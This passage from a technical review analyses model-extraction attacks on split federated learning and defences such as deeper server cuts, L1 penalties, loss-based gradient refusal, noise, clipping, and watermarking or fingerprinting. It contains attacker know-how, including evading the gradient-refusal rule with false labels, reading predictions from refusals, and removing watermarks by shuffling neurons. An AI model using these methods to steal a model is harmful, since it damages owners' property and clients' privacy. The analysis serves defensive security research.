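The surrogate performed well on the classes it was trained on. Assuming it got every image from the other classes wrong, its accuracy was 97% with two classes, 90% with four and 87% with six or eight, though the task is easier with fewer classes to choose between. The low overall scores therefore don't show that uneven data protect the server's layers. An attacker could avoid the limit by generating images for all ten labels, as the version without real images already does.

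That change alone might not be enough, because the surrogate could still favour the attacker's own classes. In the printed algorithm, half of each batch is real images and half is blends. If the real images came from two classes and the blends covered all ten, each of the attacker's classes would make up 30% of the batch and each of the others 5%. The attacker would probably also need to use fewer real images or give them less weight. Neither study tested this.

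For the attacker without real images, uneven data lowered the surrogate's accuracy mostly by making the target worse. The gap between the two stayed between 7 and 8.3 points as the number of classes per client fell from ten to four. With two classes per client, the surrogate was 2.2 points more accurate than the target, possibly because the attacker generates every label equally often while the honest clients don't supply every class equally. Four honest clients with two classes each can cover at most eight of the ten classes, so the target may have had no ordinary training images for some classes.

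The target was also less accurate when the attacker had no real images, by 0.9 points with evenly divided data and by more than 7 points when each client held two or four classes. The synthetic images may do more harm when honest clients supply few or no real examples of a class to counteract them. The random assignment of classes could also have differed between the runs. There are no results for the same clients without an attacker, so it is unclear how much of the loss the attack caused.

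## What can the owner of the model do?

An owner can keep more layers on the server, make the clients' layers less useful to a thief, withhold or distort some gradients, or mark the model to prove a theft later. Every defence tested so far fails against an attacker who has a few hundred real images, lowers the model's accuracy, or exposes the clients' data.

### Keeping more layers on the server

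Every attack becomes less effective as $N$ grows, so the obvious defence is a large $N$. A larger $N$ makes the client-side part less useful to an attacker. When Li, Rakin and colleagues trained the target from scratch, an attacker with 5,000 real images gained 17 points of accuracy from building on the client-side part at $N=5$, but only 6 at $N=8$.

A large $N$ also hinders an attacker who wants to use the copy to make adversarial images, but only near the top of the range. In targeted attacks, which try to make the target give a particular wrong label, images made with the copy succeeded 99.5% of the time at $N=6$, 73.4% at $N=7$ and 34.2% at $N=8$.

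The clients pay for this protection. The server receives all their activations, and an activation that has passed through only a few layers still contains most of the image. In a model inversion attack, the server trains a second network to turn activations back into images, using images of its own, and then runs it on the clients' activations. Li, Rakin and colleagues gave their server 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for this purpose, which is generous. They measured the clients' protection by the mean squared error between the original pixel values $x_j$ and the reconstructed ones $\hat x_j$:

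$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j-\hat x_j)^2 .$$

A higher error means a worse reconstruction and therefore more privacy. Li, Chen and colleagues require an error above 0.025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.025}\approx 0.16$ per pixel.

To meet this requirement, the owner tries different cuts on a similar dataset and gives the clients the fewest layers that keep the error above 0.025. For VGG-11, Li, Chen and colleagues arrive at six client layers on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100 ($N=5$ and $N=6$, respectively). So if the owner follows this rule on CIFAR-10, Train-ME can copy the model to within about a point, given 1,000 images.

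The owner's position may be worse than this, because the 2023 study contradicts the later claim that $N=5$ is safe. Its error for an undefended VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.0114 at $N=5$ and 0.0217 at $N=4$, both below 0.025. The two studies may have trained the target or the inversion network differently. But if the 2023 figures are right, the owner would have to keep fewer than four layers, and at $N=4$ the Train-ME copy was already within half a point of the target (91.02% against 91.45%).

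An owner could ease the trade-off by making activations harder to invert. Li, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier method, ResSFL, that gives clients the same privacy with fewer client-side layers, provided the owner has a similar dataset for pretraining. They conclude that protecting the clients' images can also protect the model, because it allows a larger $N$. However, Li, Rakin and colleagues report that existing methods don't protect images adequately when the client holds fewer than three layers of VGG-11, so the largest usable value is about $N=8$. The model would still be well protected at that value, but neither study measured extraction and reconstruction on a model protected this way.

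Cutting the network early has other drawbacks. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, compared eight cuts of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When clients held only the first layer, they had to send eight times as much data as when they held nearly the whole network, and the model's accuracy was 81.65% instead of 84.62%.

### Making the clients' layers less useful

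Li, Rakin and colleagues propose L1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights in the client-side part. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where the $w_j$ are the client-side weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, so these layers extract fewer useful features and the server's layers have to do more of the work. An attacker who builds on the client-side part then has a worse starting point.

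They tested the penalty against Train-ME with 1,000 images. The table gives the results at $N=5$. Its fourth column compares the target's drop in accuracy with the copy's, both relative to the row without a penalty.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Target | Copy | Target's loss as a share of the copy's | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.71% | 90.23% | | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 46% | 0.0270 |
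| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 41% | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 49% | 0.0145 |

The strongest penalty lowers the copy's accuracy by 13.78 points, but it also lowers the target's by 6.71. At every strength, the owner gives up roughly one point for every two the copy loses, which Li, Chen and colleagues consider too much.

The tradeoff is much worse at $N=4$. The strongest penalty lowers the target's score by 8.49 points and the copy's by 10.46, so the target loses about four fifths as much as the copy does, and the copy is still only 2.4 points behind.

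The weakest penalty at $N=5$ is the best-supported option. The owner's model loses 1.28 points, and the reconstruction error rises from 0.0114 to 0.0270, enough to meet the 0.025 requirement. Oddly, stronger penalties bring the error back down, and the results don't explain why. Even with the weakest penalty, the attack still largely succeeds, since a thief would get a copy with 87.45% accuracy.

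The penalty also depends on the clients, because they update the layers it applies to. A dishonest client could leave it out. One such client in ten would have little effect on the average, but a larger group might weaken the defence. Neither study tested the penalty against an attack that uses gradients.

### Refusing gradients to clients with a low loss

Li, Chen and colleagues suggest a cheaper defence aimed at EMGAN, their attack on models still in training. The server computes each client's training loss anyway. Under their rule, it returns the gradient only if

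$$\mathcal L_{\text{client}} > \beta\,\bar{\mathcal L},$$

where $\bar{\mathcal L}$ is the average training loss and $\beta$ is a constant that the owner chooses. The attacker tends to have an unusually low loss. It trains its generator precisely to lower the target's loss, and if it also has 50 real images, the target can soon memorise them.

The defence cut EMGAN's accuracy from 81.25% to 38% when the attacker had no real images. When the attacker had a few, accuracy fell to 75%, a drop Li, Chen and colleagues give as 8%. They say this attacker had 1% of the training data, but they probably meant 0.1%, or 50 images, because the drop fits the 83.65% accuracy they report elsewhere for an attacker with that amount.

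If so, the defence removed all of the benefit of gradients and no other advantage. An attacker who trained the surrogate alongside the target without gradients reached 76.45% with 50 images and 84.56% with 200. No rule about gradients can push an attacker below what it achieves without them. The defence is therefore useful against free-riders, but not against ordinary participants who turn dishonest.

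It also needs honest clients to have plenty of data. Suppose four honest clients have a loss of 0.30 and the attacker has 0.05. The average is 0.25, so with $\beta=0.5$ the threshold is 0.125, and the server refuses only the attacker. Now suppose that the honest clients are phones with a few dozen photographs each. The target memorises those as well, and their loss falls to 0.06. The average is then 0.058 and the threshold 0.029, so everyone gets gradients, including the attacker. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 would shut out the attacker, but also any honest client whose loss briefly dipped to 0.05. (The numbers are invented, but Li, Chen and colleagues report that the defence stops working in this situation for this reason.)

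The study doesn't report the value of $\beta$ used or the target's accuracy under the defence, although it does report that honest clients were unaffected. It also doesn't report any test against an attacker who knew the rule. Such an attacker could get round it in at least two ways, neither of which the study discusses.

If the server checks only the average loss over a batch of 128 examples, the attacker can raise that average by giving ten of them false labels. With a loss of 5 on each of those and 0.05 on the rest, the average rises from 0.05 to 0.44, well above the minimum of 0.125. Checking every example separately would prevent this, but would still let through most of the queries used for gradient matching. That attack sends each image under all ten labels, and if the target is confident, nine of them produce a high loss.

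The refusals also leak information. With cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69 means a probability above one half, so once the threshold has fallen below 0.69, the server can refuse at most one label per image, and that label is the target's prediction. An attacker could send an image under each label and see which one gets no gradient. This would be slow if the server checked only batch averages, because the attacker would have to fill a batch with copies of one image under one label. If the server checked each image separately, it would take ten queries per image. The owner would then be providing the predictions it meant to withhold. To avoid that, the server could return a small random gradient instead of nothing.

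### Adding noise to gradients, or clipping them

Neither study of split federated learning tested noise or clipping against extraction. It is possible to work out some of what they would do.

Noise would hurt gradient matching most, since the surrogate has to reproduce every number in the gradient. But the attacker can put many copies of an activation into one batch and average the returned gradients, and a hundred copies would cut independent noise to a tenth. The server could prevent this by always using the same noise for the same activation, though the attacker might then vary the activation slightly.

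EMGAN would be harder to stop with noise, because it uses gradients much as an honest client does. Both pass the gradient back through their own layers and make a small update to some weights, and over many updates the noise partly cancels for both. Noise strong enough to ruin the attacker's generator may well ruin the client-side part of the model too.

Dai and colleagues tested how much adding noise to the gradients that clients receive harms honest training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 to 100. Without noise, accuracy was about 92% wherever they cut the network. With noise, it was 87.1% when clients held only the first of the network's four main stages, 64.6% when they held three and 39.5% when they held all four. The noise affects only the updates to the clients' layers, so it does less damage when clients hold few of them, but extraction is already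 hardest in that case.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$ and keeps its direction. This would interfere with recovering predictions from gradients, because the recovery depends on their lengths. In the earlier two-class example, the gradients had lengths 1 and 4, from which the attacker could calculate a probability of $4/5$ for class 1. With $C=2$, the lengths become 1 and 2, and the same calculation gives $2/3$, so the attacker still identifies the more likely class but gets its probability wrong. With $C=1$, the lengths are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them about the prediction, but a limit this low also shortens many honest participants' gradients.

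### Deliberately inconsistent gradients

Gradient matching fails against a changing target, so the owner of a stable model might try to make its gradients inconsistent on purpose. The closest published method is Gradient Mirage, but Miao and colleagues designed it to defend against the attack described earlier, in which a curious server recovers a client's text from the gradients the client sends.

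Gradient Mirage changes the outgoing gradient in three ways:

- It computes the gradient from a loss over only some of the words, while the client's own last layers still learn from all of them.
- It multiplies each word's contribution by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000.
- It turns the gradient in a random direction near the original one, without changing its length.

Miao and colleagues tested the defence on three language models with seven or eight billion weights, and report that it gave much better protection than other defences while harming training about as much. Simpler distortions did badly on a set of programming exercises. Deleting most of the gradient's entries left the recovered text essentially perfect, with an overlap score of 1.00 out of 1. Randomly replacing entries with noise lowered the score to 0.94, and a stronger noise mechanism lowered it to 0.56.

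None of these results concerns model extraction, and the method would be much less effective if a server used it against clients. Honest clients would need to know the average factor, 1,750, to scale their updates correctly. A dishonest client could also divide by it, leaving an error of at most a seventh in each gradient's length. Examples left out of the loss would have a gradient of zero, so the attacker could discard them. Only the random turning would remain, and because it is centred on the true direction, the attacker could average it out over repeated queries. A server trying to recover labels can't do this, because in that setting it can't ask the client to repeat a query.

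### U-shaped splitting gives the model away

U-shaped splitting protects the clients' labels but makes the server send the output of its layers to the client. In the version that Dai and colleagues use, those outputs are the class scores.

The client can then train a surrogate $\hat S_\theta$ directly on the server's outputs $S(A_i)$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \lVert \hat S_\theta(A_i) - S(A_i)\rVert^2 .$$

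The attacker no longer needs second derivatives, false labels, a generator or even unusual queries. An honest client sends real activations and receives the matching outputs in every epoch, so a dishonest one can follow the protocol exactly and record each pair. In a ten-client system with 50,000 training images, the last epoch alone would supply 5,000 pairs from a model that has almost stopped changing. The attacker does no damage to the target, and the server has nothing to detect.

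The owner also can no longer use the loss-based rule, because the client now computes the loss. Someone who wants to protect both the clients' labels and the server's layers therefore can't rely on U-shaped splitting alone. Neither study of split federated learning attacked a U-shaped system, but the attacks that Li, Rakin and colleagues ran with predictions visible succeeded, which suggests that a U-shaped system would be easy to attack.

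### Proving a theft afterwards

A watermark is a hidden pattern the owner puts into a model during training and can later look for in a suspected copy. A fingerprint, as used here, is a set of unusual inputs to which only the owner's model should give certain answers. Neither prevents extraction. They help the owner only if a copy extracted through gradients inherits the mark, which depends on where the mark is.

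The server can mark the clients' layers using Sigil, a method from Dai and colleagues. It picks a secret random matrix and a secret string of 50 bits. Multiplying an activation by the matrix gives 50 numbers, whose signs the server reads as bits. During training, the server adds an extra gradient to the one it returns, which pushes the client's layers towards activations whose bits match the string. Even when the extra gradient was at most 1% as long as the real one, at least 99% of the bits matched, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points.

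To check a suspect model, the owner feeds random inputs through its first layers and counts the bits that match the owner's mark. Dai and colleagues require 70% of the bits to match. They set this threshold by testing 100 random marks on each of 30 unmarked models, which makes a false accusation very unlikely.

Train-ME and EMGAN reuse the client-side part, so the finished copy should contain Sigil's mark if the thief leaves those layers unchanged, although no one has tested this. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reordering the neurons at the cut can destroy the mark without affecting accuracy. A thief who is training new layers anyway can easily do this by shuffling the activations first and training the new layers on the shuffled version. The owner also needs access to the suspect's internal activations, which a thief who offers the copy as an online service won't provide.

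RISE, a method by Tang and colleagues, puts the owner's mark into the weights of the server's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. The server adds a term to its loss that pushes secret combinations of these weights to be positive or negative, and reading the signs later recovers a bit string. All the bits survived when Tang and colleagues retrained, pruned or compressed the marked model.

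Those tests start from the stolen weights, whereas an extracted surrogate starts from random weights and is trained only to behave like the target. That training would not push it to reproduce the secret signs, so about half the bits should match by chance. With this mark, the owner would catch someone who broke into the server, but probably not a client who copied the model through gradients.

RISE also lets each client add its own mark by training on images that carry a private pattern and a chosen wrong label. Clients check their marks by sending such images to the server and looking at the predictions, which requires the access that the owner wanted to refuse. Tang and colleagues use the same marks to identify free-riders. In their test, one free-rider that did no training failed to produce a working pattern, and another that tried to forge one succeeded only 18.53% of the time. An EMGAN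 attacker might do better, since it sends training examples throughout training and could add a pattern to some of them.

The owner can use a model's mistakes to recognize copies of it. In *Adversarial Example Based Fingerprinting for Robust Copyright Protection in Split Learning*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2025) choose 100 slightly altered images that the model gets wrong and train it to keep giving those wrong answers. The owner checks a suspect model by having it classify the images, which works even if the model is only available as an online service. On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the expected answer for 98% of the images and lost 0.65 percentage points of accuracy.

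They come closest to testing whether an extracted model inherits the fingerprints. Their attacker inferred the training labels from intercepted gradients and trained a new model on those labels. With the deepest cut they tried on CIFAR-10, this model had 71.3% accuracy and recognised all the fingerprints (or 98% of them, according to another passage).

The result doesn't settle whether a surrogate inherits fingerprints, because Lin and colleagues don't make clear which images the thief trained it on. If those images included the fingerprint images, the surrogate learned the wrong answers directly from the data. A client running EMGAN would not have the fingerprint images. The reported accuracy is also hard to interpret, because on MNIST the surrogate scored 100%, higher than the 98.83% of the model it was copied from.

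A surrogate may still inherit the target's fingerprints. At $N=5$, the Train-ME surrogate repeated at least half of the target's ordinary mistakes, and it shares the layers that first process an altered image. But altered images often fool independently trained models too, so a match might not prove theft, and Lin and colleagues report no test on unrelated models. An owner would have to run the fingerprints on both extracted surrogates and models trained independently on similar data, and show a clear difference.
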